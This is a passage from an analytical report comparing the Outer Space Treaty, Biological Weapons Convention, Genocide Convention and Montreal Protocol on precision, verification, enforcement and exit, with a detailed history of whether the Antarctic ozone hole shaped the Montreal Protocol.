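Article XIII makes the convention permanent but allows a party to leave if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The party must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the Security Council. Abbott and colleagues trace this clause to the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 and point out that the departing state judges whether the events were extraordinary. The notice period is also short compared with those in other agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites a study of 86 agreements in which four months was at the 28th percentile.

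### The Genocide Convention

The Genocide Convention defines genocide as criminal law defines a crime, by an act and an intention. The five acts listed in Article II are genocide only when the perpetrator intends to destroy all or part of a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. No other kind of group is covered, which excludes political parties and social classes. The article does not specify how large a part of a group the perpetrator must intend to destroy, or what makes a group ethnical. Article III also makes conspiracy, incitement, attempts and complicity punishable, and Article IV applies to rulers and officials as well as private individuals.

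Enforcement begins with national courts. Each party must pass laws with effective penalties (Article V) and extradite suspects in line with its laws and treaties (Article VII). Article VI provides for trial in the state where the crime took place or before an international tribunal whose jurisdiction the parties have accepted. No such tribunal existed in 1948. Trial in national courts was often useless, since a government that had organised a genocide on its own territory was unlikely to prosecute its own members.

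Article IX is stronger because it lets any party to a dispute about the convention bring it to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for cases between states, including disputes over a state's own responsibility for genocide. None of the other three treaties has a comparable clause. However, the convention has no rule on reservations, so a state could try to join without accepting Article IX. Article VIII also lets a party call on UN bodies to act, a right that most parties already had as UN members. The convention does not create a monitoring body or require parties to report on what they have done.

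The convention's first term is ten years and each later term is five, and a party that wants to leave must give notice at least six months before a term ends (Article XIV). The current term ends in January 2031, so a government that decided to leave in December 2026 would remain bound for more than four years. If withdrawals reduced the number of parties below sixteen, the convention would lapse (Article XV). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* found no such condition in any of the treaties it surveyed, which did not include this one.

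### The Montreal Protocol

The protocol's central rule is based on a calculation of consumption. The annex lists the eight chemicals and gives each an ozone depleting potential, which measures how much damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of a common CFC. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, with each amount multiplied by that potential (Articles 1 and 3).

Suppose a country made 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986, imported 10 tonnes of CFC-11 and exported 20 tonnes of CFC-12. CFC-113 has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.8 and the others 1.0, so the country's calculated consumption, which becomes its baseline, is 100 + 40 + 10 − 20 = 130. Article 2 limited consumption to the baseline from July 1989, to 80 per cent of it from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998, which for this country means 130, 104 and 65. For halons it imposed only a freeze,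 from 1992.

Much of the text consists of exceptions to this rule:

- **Developing countries.** A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay every step by ten years, provided it stayed under that level (Article 5). A country of 100 million people could thus use up to 30,000 tonnes a year in the meantime.
- **Extra production.** From 1998 a country could produce up to 65 per cent of its 1986 level, rather than 50, to supply developing countries or to let producers in different countries consolidate their plants.
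- **Joint limits.** Members of the European Community could meet the consumption limits together (Article 2(8)).
- **Finished goods.** A refrigerator that contained CFCs did not count as a controlled substance (Article 1(4)).

States that did not join faced trade restrictions. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from them within a year of entry into force, and from 1993 developing countries that had joined could not export to them. From the same date, other parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties from their own consumption, so those exports counted against their limits. Parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, so that imports of them from non-parties could be banned, and to consider a ban on products made with the chemicals. A state that obeyed the rules without joining could win an exemption if the parties agreed that it complied (Article 4).

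The protocol provided only modest checks on compliance. Parties had to report their production, imports and exports every year (Article 7), and panels of experts were to assess the controls at least every four years (Article 6), but there was no provision for inspections. The 1987 text also had no procedure for dealing with a party that broke the limits, because Article 8 left this to the parties' first meeting. The original protocol was therefore stricter with non-parties than with parties that broke its limits.

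The protocol's most unusual feature is its adjustment procedure. Parties must first try to agree on deeper cuts by consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the cuts, provided they account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after notification (Article 2(9)). Adding a new chemical to the controls is harder because it follows the ozone convention's amendment procedure, which binds only states that accept the change. The parties could also loosen the treaty by cancelling the 50 per cent cut before it took effect, which required a two-thirds vote representing two-thirds of consumption (Article 2(4)).

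The protocol forbids reservations (Article 18). Under Article 19 a party can withdraw only after four years, with a year's notice.

### Four possible breaches

A simple way to compare the precision of the texts is to imagine a possible breach of each treaty and ask whether the wording is clear enough to determine if the treaty was broken.

A nuclear warhead in orbit breaks Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, whatever its purpose. Private ownership would make no difference, because states are responsible for their companies. Only borderline cases are in doubt. The treaty does not define how much of a circuit counts as being in orbit, so a state could argue that a warhead that came down before completing one was never in orbit. Proving that a satellite contains a warhead would be difficult, since nobody has a right to look inside.

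Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether a stock of anthrax is lawful depends on how much the state holds, in what form and for what purpose. A few vials in a vaccine laboratory are lawful, but tonnes of dried spores next to a bomb-filling plant would break the convention. In cases between these extremes, usually only the state itself knows the facts needed to apply the test.

Killing a political group is not genocide under the wording of Article II, even if the killers intend to destroy the entire group. Lawyers can still argue about the facts, because a regime may call people political enemies when it is killing them for their religion or ethnicity. The killings may also break other rules of international law.

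CFC consumption at 60 per cent of the 1986 level after July 1998 breaks the Montreal Protocol unless an exception applies. The country in the example would have a calculated consumption of 78 against a limit of 65. Official records and the country's own figures would show whether it was a developing country below 0.3 kilograms per person, whether it shared a limit with other members of the European Community, and whether the parties had voted to cancel the cut. Production at 60 per cent could be lawful, because the ceiling for production was 65 per cent.

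The wording therefore gives an answer in three of the four cases, and the exception is a pre-disaster treaty. But other governments had no right to check the facts about the warhead or the anthrax, and for CFCs they depended on each government to report its own figures honestly.

### Scoring the texts

The table scores each treaty from 0 to 4 on each feature. The precision scores apply Abbott and colleagues' scale to each treaty's central ban or limit. For the other features, 0 means the treaty has no provision and 4 means its provision is close to the strongest in any well-known treaty. A high score for exit means the treaty is hard to leave. The scores are rough judgements, and a reasonable reader might change several by a point.

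| Feature | Outer Space Treaty (before) | Biological Weapons Convention (before) | Genocide Convention (after) | Montreal Protocol (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 2: bans only some weapons in orbit | 4: bans a whole class of weapon | 2: protects four kinds of group | 2: covers eight chemicals, halves five |
| Precision | 3: clear for nuclear weapons, vaguer for others | 1: depends on purpose | 3: closed lists, open wording on intent | 4: numbers and dates |
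| Verification | 1: visits on the Moon | 1: consultation | 0: none | 2: yearly data |
| Enforcement | 1: liability for damage | 1: complaint to the Security Council | 3: national trials and a world court | 2: trade limits on outsiders |
| Adjustment | 1: binds only those who accept | 1: binds only those who accept | 1: a request to the General Assembly | 4: binding votes |
| Exit | 1: a year's notice | 2: reasons required | 3: fixed terms | 2: none for four years |

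The post-disaster texts average 3.5 for precision, against 2 for the pre-disaster texts, which gives some support to the claim that they are more exact. But the Outer Space Treaty and the Genocide Convention have the same score, so the gap comes from the Montreal Protocol, which scores highest, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which scores lowest. The gap could easily be luck. Two of the six possible pairs of treaties have an average as high as 3.5, so if the labels "before" and "after" meant nothing, a gap this large in favour of "after" would still appear one time in three.

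The scores also depend on which clause is compared. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty reserves space for the benefit of all countries, and it would be hard to show that a government had broken it. If the score covered the whole treaty, the treaty's precision score would fall to 1 or 2 and the claim would look stronger.

The four texts give less support to the broader belief that treaties get stronger after a disaster. The Biological Weapons Convention has the widest ban, and the Genocide Convention has the weakest verification. On average, the two post-disaster treaties score no higher than the other two on verification and lower on scope. They score higher on enforcement, adjustment and exit, but the adjustment score comes entirely from the Montreal Protocol.

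The difference in exit terms fits the prediction that negotiators who know more accept longer commitments. The result for adjustment does not fit the expectation of Young and the rational design school that post-disaster treaties would need less flexibility. The Montreal Protocol combines exact numbers with a procedure for changing them, as one might expect if exact duties increase the demand for flexible terms.

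A precise treaty is also not necessarily strict. Abbott and colleagues note that cautious drivers may go more slowly when told to drive slowly than when given a limit of 55 miles an hour. The Montreal Protocol set a precise limit, but it still let rich countries use half as many CFCs as before. The Biological Weapons Convention is vague about where its limit lies but allows nothing beyond it.

### Timing or subject matter

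Both pre-disaster treaties restrict weapons and neither post-disaster treaty does, so other treaties have to supply the missing combinations of timing and subject.

Arms treaties can be very precise even when no disaster has come first. Abbott and colleagues class the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union with the Montreal Protocol, as binding and precise treaties that give little authority to outside bodies. They also call the partial test ban of 1963 "quite precise". The two countries had not fought a nuclear war before any of these arms treaties, though the test ban came shortly after the warning of the Cuban missile crisis.

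Knowing that a treaty concerns arms does not explain much about its verification either, because arms treaties are verified in such different ways. Wasil and colleagues contrast the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections, with START I and with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors make routine visits and can also investigate suspected violations. International organisations help to monitor most of the disarmament agreements in Koremenos's random sample, so if being an arms treaty determined verification, the Biological Weapons Convention should probably have had a monitoring body too.

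A narrower property of the subject explains more, namely whether the thing a treaty limits can be counted and whether it has lawful uses. Missiles in silos can be counted, and long-range nuclear missiles have no civilian use. Tonnes of CFCs can also be counted, and a tonne does the same damage whoever releases it. Germs multiply, so a count soon goes out of date, and medicine needs many of the same germs as a weapons programme. One would therefore expect exact numbers in the Montreal Protocol and the American–Soviet treaties and a vague standard in the Biological Weapons Convention, whether they came before or after a disaster. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits this pattern less well, because its parties accepted inspections even though many chemicals also have peaceful uses.

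The subject of the Genocide Convention probably also helps explain why its definition is precise. Human rights agreements are on average much less precise than economic ones, but a treaty that creates a crime must define it precisely enough for a judge to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty. When states negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States pressed for precise definitions of each offence to limit the court's discretion.

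Differences in enforcement also depend partly on a treaty's subject. States can refuse to import CFCs from a country that stays outside a treaty, but they can't use import bans this way against genocide. Courts are better suited to crimes because there are culprits to try. Exact wording and courts may also be partial substitutes. Koremenos (2011) suggests that very exact wording can make a procedure for settling disputes over interpretation unnecessary, and Abbott and colleagues add that imprecise rules can work well when a court or agency has the authority to interpret them. On this reasoning, the Montreal Protocol could manage without a strong court because its limits were numbers, while the Genocide Convention needed one to interpret its definition. The Biological Weapons Convention has neither exact wording nor an independent interpreter, which is a more serious weakness than vagueness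 alone.

Subject matter thus explains the treaties' precision better than timing does, and it explains their form of enforcement at least as well. The strongest evidence for timing is in the withdrawal clauses, where no obvious feature of crime or chemicals accounts for the longer commitments. Even that evidence is thin, because after its first four years the Montreal Protocol is only a little harder to leave than the Outer Space Treaty.

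But subject matter does not fully explain precision. The ozone convention of March 1985 concerned the same problem and the same chemicals as the Montreal Protocol, and governments could count those chemicals just as well then. Abbott and colleagues class the convention as binding but imprecise and the protocol as binding and precise. In thirty months, states moved from "appropriate measures" to percentages and dates. The discovery of the ozone hole became public during those months, but whether it caused the change depends on what the negotiators knew and when.

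## Was the Montreal Protocol written before or after the ozone disaster?

The ozone convention of March 1985 set no limit on any chemical, and the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited eight. British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica two months after the convention, and people disagree about whether the hole explains the difference. The chief American negotiator rejected that explanation, but at least one of his colleagues and many later writers accept it. Both sides can cite documents from the time.

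### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan were studying rocket exhaust when they worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could start a chain reaction that destroys ozone for decades. At the time scientists thought very little free chlorine existed there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a source. CFCs are so stable that they survive in the lower atmosphere and drift slowly upwards until radiation breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground and cause skin cancer and cataracts.

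Some governments acted before the hypothesis was proved. In 1977 the US Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate substances that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, and in 1978 the agency banned most CFC spray cans. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1981)734* (1981) records a weaker European decision of 1980, which froze the capacity to produce the two main CFCs and cut their use in spray cans by at least 30 per cent. UNEP decided in 1981 to draft a global convention. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat might be smaller than scientists had thought.

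Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland formed the Toronto Group in 1983 to press for limits on CFCs, and the United States joined late that year. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, describes the deadlock that followed. The group wanted other countries to cut CFCs in spray cans, as some of its members already had. The European Community offered a cap on production capacity, which would have frozen market shares without cutting emissions much. In January 1985 the American delegation described a new Harvard theory that the ozone layer could collapse once chlorine passed a certain threshold, and the Community's negotiators called it "alarmist".

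Diplomats went to Vienna in March 1985 expecting a convention without controls. In *Action Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State*, Malone asked for permission to sign it and explained that the text of a separate protocol on CFC emissions was "not yet satisfactory". But the conference passed an American resolution asking UNEP to restart the talks and aim for a binding protocol in 1987.

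In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the numbers were hard to believe. American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the drop because their computers treated readings so far below the predicted range as errors and rejected them.

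Formal negotiations on the protocol opened in December 1986 and ended in Montreal on 16 September 1987, when 24 countries and the European Community signed it. In the weeks around the signing, scientists were flying a converted spy plane through the ozone hole to measure its chemistry. They released their first results on 30 September, two weeks after the signing. The ozone column in mid-September had been about 15 per cent lower than in the worst previous year, and the State Department cabled American embassies that "both chemical and meteorological mechanisms" seemed to be at work.

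On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* gives the loss over the Northern Hemisphere as 1.7 to 3 per cent. The panel attributed both this loss and the Antarctic hole to CFCs and halons. In June 1990 the parties to the protocol met in London and replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out.

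### The evidence for prevention

Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, told a Senate committee that the Montreal Protocol was "not a response to harmful developments or events" (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). He called it preventive action against dangers that scientists had predicted but not yet shown.

When the Montreal Protocol was being negotiated, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at the ground showed a decline. The Antarctic ozone hole was alarming, but most scientists considered it an anomaly because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes.

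Benedick held the same view at the time, which matters because he testified eighteen years after the event and a diplomat has some interest in being remembered for foresight. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, cites Benedick's January 1988 *Washington Post* article, "The Ozone Treaty: Acting Before the Disaster", which appeared before the Trends Panel reported.

The best evidence for his account is a June 1987 memo in which the staff of the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet body, asked President Reagan to choose the American position on "chemicals believed capable of future depletion of stratospheric ozone". They told him that most scientists expected significant depletion by 2040 unless governments acted, but they did not mention the Antarctic hole, which had been public for two years. The State Department and the EPA wanted a strong treaty and had good reason to bring up the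 hole if they thought it would persuade him. The omission is not conclusive, since other agencies in the council doubted the science and may have kept a disputed subject out of the memo. Still, Reagan's instructions to the delegation, published by the National Security Archive, repeat the phrase about future depletion.

The Vienna resolution also supports this, since in it states set 1987 as the target for a protocol before anyone outside a small group knew of the hole. Militello concludes that the discovery had a negligible impact on the negotiations, but his footnote cites Benedick's book and one other, so his support is only partly independent of Benedick.

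### The evidence that the hole spurred the controls

Popular accounts usually say that the discovery of the ozone hole frightened the world into action. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief, describes negotiators as "spurred on" by it. Goodman and Bogart, in *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, a teaching case from Georgetown University, say the hole prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its discussions with American industry and foreign governments. These writers already knew how events had turned out, and by then it was common knowledge that CFCs had caused the hole.

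A New Zealand newspaper article in Papers Past is harder to dismiss, because the reporter wrote it only about two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, before the protocol had produced any effects. *Protocol expected to help save ozone* says that growing concern among scientists had "hastened" the protocol, particularly since the hole was discovered. It also says that global ozone had fallen by about 3 per cent since 1980. So at least some people already thought depletion was happening, contrary to the picture Benedick gave the Senate.

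Robert Reinstein, who represented the United States in negotiating the protocol's articles on controls, trade and developing countries, called the discovery of the ozone hole "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" in an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories. He said the Nordic countries and New Zealand were especially worried because depletion was greatest near the poles. But he did not explain how the hole changed anyone's position, and he attended his first negotiating session only in April 1987.

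Benedick himself also reports that in 1985 the British government, which opposed strict controls, stopped funding the Antarctic team that had found the hole. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association paid instead, because American companies wanted to settle the question one way or the other. Firms that regarded the hole as a curiosity are unlikely to have paid for the research.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Negotiators could decline to use the ozone hole as evidence, because they could not explain it, and still feel that they had less time. The documents support a claim that the hole sped up the talks or made some governments more willing to compromise, but not that it started the talks. Nobody can tell whether the talks would have failed without it. The earlier round had ended without controls, so a target date alone did not guarantee them.

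### Industry, scientists, Washington and the public

Chemical companies had their own reasons to stop opposing limits on CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, spent about $70 million on possible substitutes in the late 1970s and patented a process for making the leading one in 1980. In 1986 it announced support for international limits on the growth of emissions. An alliance of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls that September, three months before the formal talks began. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues from this history that substitutes made the treaty possible, and quotes a DuPont manager on the "billion-pound market" for them.

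Substitutes may explain why American firms tolerated a treaty, but not why it required a 50 percent cut in CFCs. In 1987 neither producers nor users accepted that a phase-out was feasible. According to Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, the industry in 1988 still did not expect to make the main substitute on a commercial scale before 1993. American firms also feared that if the talks failed, the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone, leaving European rivals unrestricted.

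European companies resisted for longer, and the Community defended their interests so closely that American negotiators once found an official instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. The Community wanted to limit only production, while the Americans wanted to limit consumption. The Community exported about 40 per cent of its output, so under a production limit its firms could have kept supplying their home market by exporting less, leaving countries that relied on imports short. Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission worked out a compromise over dinner that limited both and let companies shift production between plants. Neither was authorised to propose it, so they persuaded a Swedish delegate to do so. The protocol has separate ceilings for production and consumption because of this trade dispute, not because of the Antarctic ozone hole.

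Haas, who drew on more than 35 interviews, argues that an "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs about a problem and its remedy, affected the timing and strictness of the controls. It did so mainly by persuading the US government and DuPont, whose choices then changed the situation for everyone else. About 150 scientists from several countries had spent more than a year on *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, an assessment of nearly 1,100 pages that gave negotiators a common body of data. The ozone hole made such experts harder to ignore, but it also embarrassed them, because their models had failed to predict it.

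The US government did most to determine the depth of the cuts. The cabinet agreed on a freeze but split over what should follow. Only the State Department and the EPA wanted a 20 per cent cut followed automatically by a further 30 per cent unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it. Some agencies wanted a vote before any second cut, and others wanted no second cut in the treaty. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, led the opposition. The president's economic advisers, who had begun as sceptics, then calculated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. The further 30 per cent would prevent another 78,700. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) published this analysis for the first time. Like the memo to Reagan, the analysis relied on long-range forecasts of skin cancer.

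Reagan sided with the State Department on every disputed point. He wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not have the answers, but six days later he had initialled the options. The National Security Archive calls what happened in between "something of a mystery". George Shultz, the secretary of state, lobbied hard. According to Time, he later suggested that Reagan's skin cancer in 1985 had helped the president see the danger, but this is a friend's guess. The main parts of the American position, including the automatic second cut and the two-thirds vote, ended up in the treaty.

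The popular account, in which a frightened public forced governments to act, seems to overstate the role of public alarm. Dialogue Earth cites an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern. The poll was taken after the signing and the news from the expedition, when concern should have been higher than during the talks. One poll in one country cannot settle the matter, and senators could respond to the voters who cared most.

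### Applying the four tests

If harm means a thinner ozone layer, it had begun by the time the Montreal Protocol was written in 1987. Springtime losses over Antarctica had accelerated from about 1979, and the northern losses that the Trends Panel later reported were also under way. But nobody had shown that depletion had injured anyone, and the treaty's main purpose was to prevent cancer.

The negotiators knew of the Antarctic hole throughout the formal talks, but they did not have the panel's findings about the Northern Hemisphere, where most of the countries that made CFCs were.

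The cause of the ozone loss was still unsettled when countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Michael McElroy, a Harvard chemist, told Congress in October 1987, after the signing, that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial gases were largely responsible. Benedick dates the proof to March 1988, and Falkner considers even a report from that month inconclusive.

The treaty was on the agenda before the ozone hole was reported. UNEP decided in 1981 to draft a convention, and the Vienna resolution called for a protocol.

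The protocol therefore counts as "after" on the first two tests, with a reservation about the first, and as "before" on the other two. The ozone hole was more a warning than a disaster. It opened each spring over a nearly empty continent and showed that the ozone layer could collapse suddenly, though in 1987 scientists still disagreed about exactly what it was a warning of.

The comparison of the four texts depends on how the protocol is classified. If it counts as a pre-disaster treaty, that group's average precision score rises from 2 to 2.7, and the Genocide Convention, which scores 3, is the only post-disaster treaty left. The gap in precision between the two groups then shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3.

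The change also makes sense of the protocol's adjustment clause, which had looked odd in a treaty from after a disaster. Theory suggested that uncertain negotiators would want flexible terms, and the protocol's negotiators were uncertain. A U.S. Department of State position paper shows that since November 1986 the Americans had sought regular scientific reviews at which the parties could add or remove chemicals and change the schedule of cuts.

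### Vienna, Montreal and London as three steps

The ozone texts of 1985, 1987 and 1990 deal with the same subject at three levels of knowledge, so comparing them is more useful than comparing an ozone treaty with a genocide treaty.

| | Vienna, 1985 | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of knowledge | No published hole | Known hole, no accepted cause | Accepted cause |
| Added to the text | Research, exchange of information, power to adopt protocols | Numerical cuts with dates, trade limits, adjustment clause | Full phase-out, more chemicals, fund for poorer countries |
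| Also new by then | Toronto Group, with US support | American industry accepts controls; large scientific assessment; Washington presses for deep cuts | Leading producers plan to stop; users find alternatives; expert panels advise a phase-out |

The biggest gain in precision came with the Montreal Protocol, which was adopted before scientists had agreed on what caused the ozone hole. The London amendments kept the same kind of rule but made it stricter. Countries could therefore agree to precise obligations before the cause was settled, though they may have needed an accepted cause to agree to a ban.

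The new science gave governments a strong reason to go beyond 50 per cent. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so halving emissions slows the build-up of chlorine without stopping it. In Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017), David Fahey, a co-chair of the protocol's scientific panel, compared the 1987 agreement to a brake pedal that only makes a car crash at a slightly lower speed. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural 0.6 parts per billion without visible effect, and the hole appeared only after the level passed 2. By 1988 the concentration in the atmosphere was about 3 parts per billion and rising. Holding it there would have made the hole permanent, so recovery required bringing it back down to 2.

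Falkner nevertheless gives companies more credit than scientists for the phase-out. In his account, the key event came in late March 1988, when DuPont endorsed an end to CFC production. The panel had not prescribed any policy, and DuPont could have defended the Montreal terms as a reasonable compromise, as most companies that used CFCs did. Hoechst, the largest German producer, followed in December. CFCs brought in only 0.5 per cent of its turnover, so it had little to lose by giving them up. Electronics firms, which had insisted that nothing else could clean their circuits, found alternatives faster than the chemical industry did. By March 1989, more than a year before the London meeting, both the European Community and the United States had promised to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000.

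But DuPont's timing is hard to explain without the science. Its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, and about three weeks later the company reversed itself. The Trends Panel reported in between. Substitutes and markets cannot have changed much in that time, and the company's managers also attributed the decision to the growing evidence. Most likely, the panel's findings prompted the decision and a decade of work on substitutes made it affordable.

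The proof does not explain everything in the London text, such as its fund for developing countries. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "rich man's problem", and India sent only a silent observer to Montreal. Many developing countries were waiting for concrete help before they joined, according to the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, an American government laboratory. The fund met that demand, which would have come up in any treaty requiring poor countries to give up a cheap chemical.

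## What the drafters of the other three treaties were reacting to

States agreed to aim for an ozone protocol before most of them had heard of the Antarctic hole, so "after the disaster" is a poor label for that treaty. The labels on the other three treaties need the same check. Drafts, votes and declassified memos show what their negotiators knew, which clauses they deleted, and why.

### Starfish Prime and bombs in orbit

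In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Streetlamps went out in Hawaii, more than 1,400 kilometres away, but the more lasting damage was in orbit. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, describes how the Earth's magnetic field trapped high-energy electrons from the explosion, which ruined the solar cells of satellites that flew through them. Only 24 satellites were in orbit, and counts of those the test damaged or destroyed range from six to eight. One was Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, which the science minister reported as "badly wounded in his solar paddles".

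The American government had reason to expect the effect. In 1958 it had secretly exploded three small nuclear weapons in space to find out whether the Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons, and President Eisenhower's science adviser told him afterwards that trapped electrons might damage equipment in orbit. The explanation therefore came before the harm, whereas with ozone the harm began years before scientists agreed on an explanation.

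The dates fit poorly with the account in Porteous (2025), *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, which traces the treaty to the Starfish Prime test. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit in September 1960. In the spring of 1962 Canada suggested a separate ban, without the usual link to general disarmament. On 26 May Kennedy issued a top-secret directive, *NSAM 156* (Kennedy, 1962), telling the State Department to form a committee on arms control in space and asking for its report by 1 July. Starfish Prime came about a week after that deadline.

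Starfish Prime showed what a nuclear explosion does in space, and the partial test ban of 1963 responded by forbidding such explosions. The Outer Space Treaty's weapons ban addresses a different danger, forbidding states to station nuclear weapons in space because people feared satellites that could drop bombs on cities. The test probably had more influence on Article IX, which requires states to consult before doing anything that might interfere with other countries' activities in space. After the test, more than 700 British scientists had similarly urged governments to discuss future experiments with the researchers those experiments might affect.

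Bombs in orbit were also an unattractive weapon. The CIA judged in 1962 that, until the end of the decade, they would compare badly with ordinary long-range missiles on accuracy, reaction time and vulnerability. Critics at the time and since have gone a little too far in concluding that the treaty banned something neither side wanted. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles, and the Soviet Union was developing a rocket that would send a warhead part of the way round the Earth and bring it down from an unexpected direction. The Soviet Union tested this system two days before signing the treaty, which did not mention incomplete orbits.

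The Cuban missile crisis had a clearer effect than Starfish Prime, though not an immediate one. On 17 October 1962, the day after Kennedy learned of the missiles, American officials proposed a ban on orbital weapons to Soviet diplomats, who replied that the United States would have to give up its foreign bases as well. By September 1963 the Soviet government had dropped that condition. Buono thinks the crisis made arms control more urgent, and the State Department revived the proposal in a paper on what to negotiate after Cuba. But by September 1963 the superpowers had also signed the test ban, and the Soviet Union had useful spy satellites of its own and had stopped objecting to American ones. Nobody can say whether the crisis, the test ban or the satellites mattered most.

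On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which called on states not to put weapons of mass destruction in space. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty closely follows its wording. In December the Assembly adopted a declaration of broader principles, including free exploration, no territorial claims and liability for damage.

### Why nobody inspects satellites

The United States normally refused arms agreements without inspection, and Eisenhower proposed in 1960 that the UN verify every launch. Kennedy's committee was concerned that an inspector looking inside a satellite for a warhead could also find a camera. The agency that ran the American spy satellites was so secret that the government did not admit its existence until 1992. The United States also had no way to detect a warhead already in orbit. The committee therefore advised Kennedy to oppose a ban.

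Kennedy asked whether it had considered a ban that each side would check with its own equipment. The Joint Chiefs objected that this would set a bad precedent and let the Soviet Union develop orbital weapons in secret, but Kennedy had accepted the idea by October 1962. Moscow disliked inspection just as much. According to Porteous, a Soviet diplomat told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department in September 1963 that his government had been "very wary" of it. Garthoff said the Americans would not insist on inspection, and the Soviet foreign minister soon made a public offer.

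The U.S. Department of State explains the lack of verification differently, saying that American tracking systems seemed adequate for detecting launches and objects in orbit. But tracking a satellite does not reveal whether it contains a bomb. The U.S. Air Force planned a satellite that could approach others and inspect them, perhaps with nuclear detectors, but cancelled it before it flew.

Secrecy therefore explains the missing clause better than the lack of a disaster. Kennedy began to give up inspection the same month that an American bomb was ruining satellites. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* adds that the United States accepted the treaty's other provisions partly to gain a legal right to fly reconnaissance satellites over other countries. Opening satellites to inspectors would have made that right less valuable.

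### The 1966 drafts

The 1963 resolutions were not binding. The approach of the first Moon landing led to a treaty. A Soviet craft made a soft landing on the Moon in early 1966, President Johnson proposed a treaty in May, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. Dembling and Arons (1967), both lawyers at NASA, compared the drafts article by article in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*. They report that delegates wanted rules in place before astronauts arrived.

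Some of the treaty is vague because the UN committee wrote it in a hurry, ahead of an expected event. The same committee had spent years on detailed agreements about rescuing astronauts and paying for damage from falling spacecraft, but it put only a short general article on each subject into the treaty and left the details for later. The Belgian delegate wanted "maximum results in a minimum time".

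The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Soviet draft covered all of space, and the Americans accepted that scope, which made the ban on bombs in orbit binding law. India and others complained that the text reserved only celestial bodies for peaceful use. But both superpowers already had military satellites, and the committee left the question of military use to disarmament talks.

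The Americans wanted every station on the Moon open to inspection "at all times", a phrase from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. The Soviet delegation wanted visits to be reciprocal and at agreed times. It also wanted any country that let one party build a satellite-tracking station on its territory to offer others the same chance. Buono writes that the Americans eventually accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice, and the Soviet side dropped its demand about tracking stations. India's delegate had suggested extending the right of access to platforms in space, but no one took this up. The treaty therefore allows visits to stations on the Moon, though no state had one, but not to the satellites that both superpowers had.

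### Germ warfare, dead sheep and the British draft

People had died from biological weapons well before 1972. During Japan's war in China in the 1930s and 1940s, the Japanese army's biological weapons programme, best known by the name of its main unit, Unit 731, killed thousands of prisoners in experiments and spread plague in Chinese towns. American officials later protected the unit's scientists from prosecution in return for their data. When the Soviet Union put twelve Japanese servicemen on trial in 1949, Western governments dismissed the evidence as propaganda. This disaster seems to have played almost no part in the negotiations.

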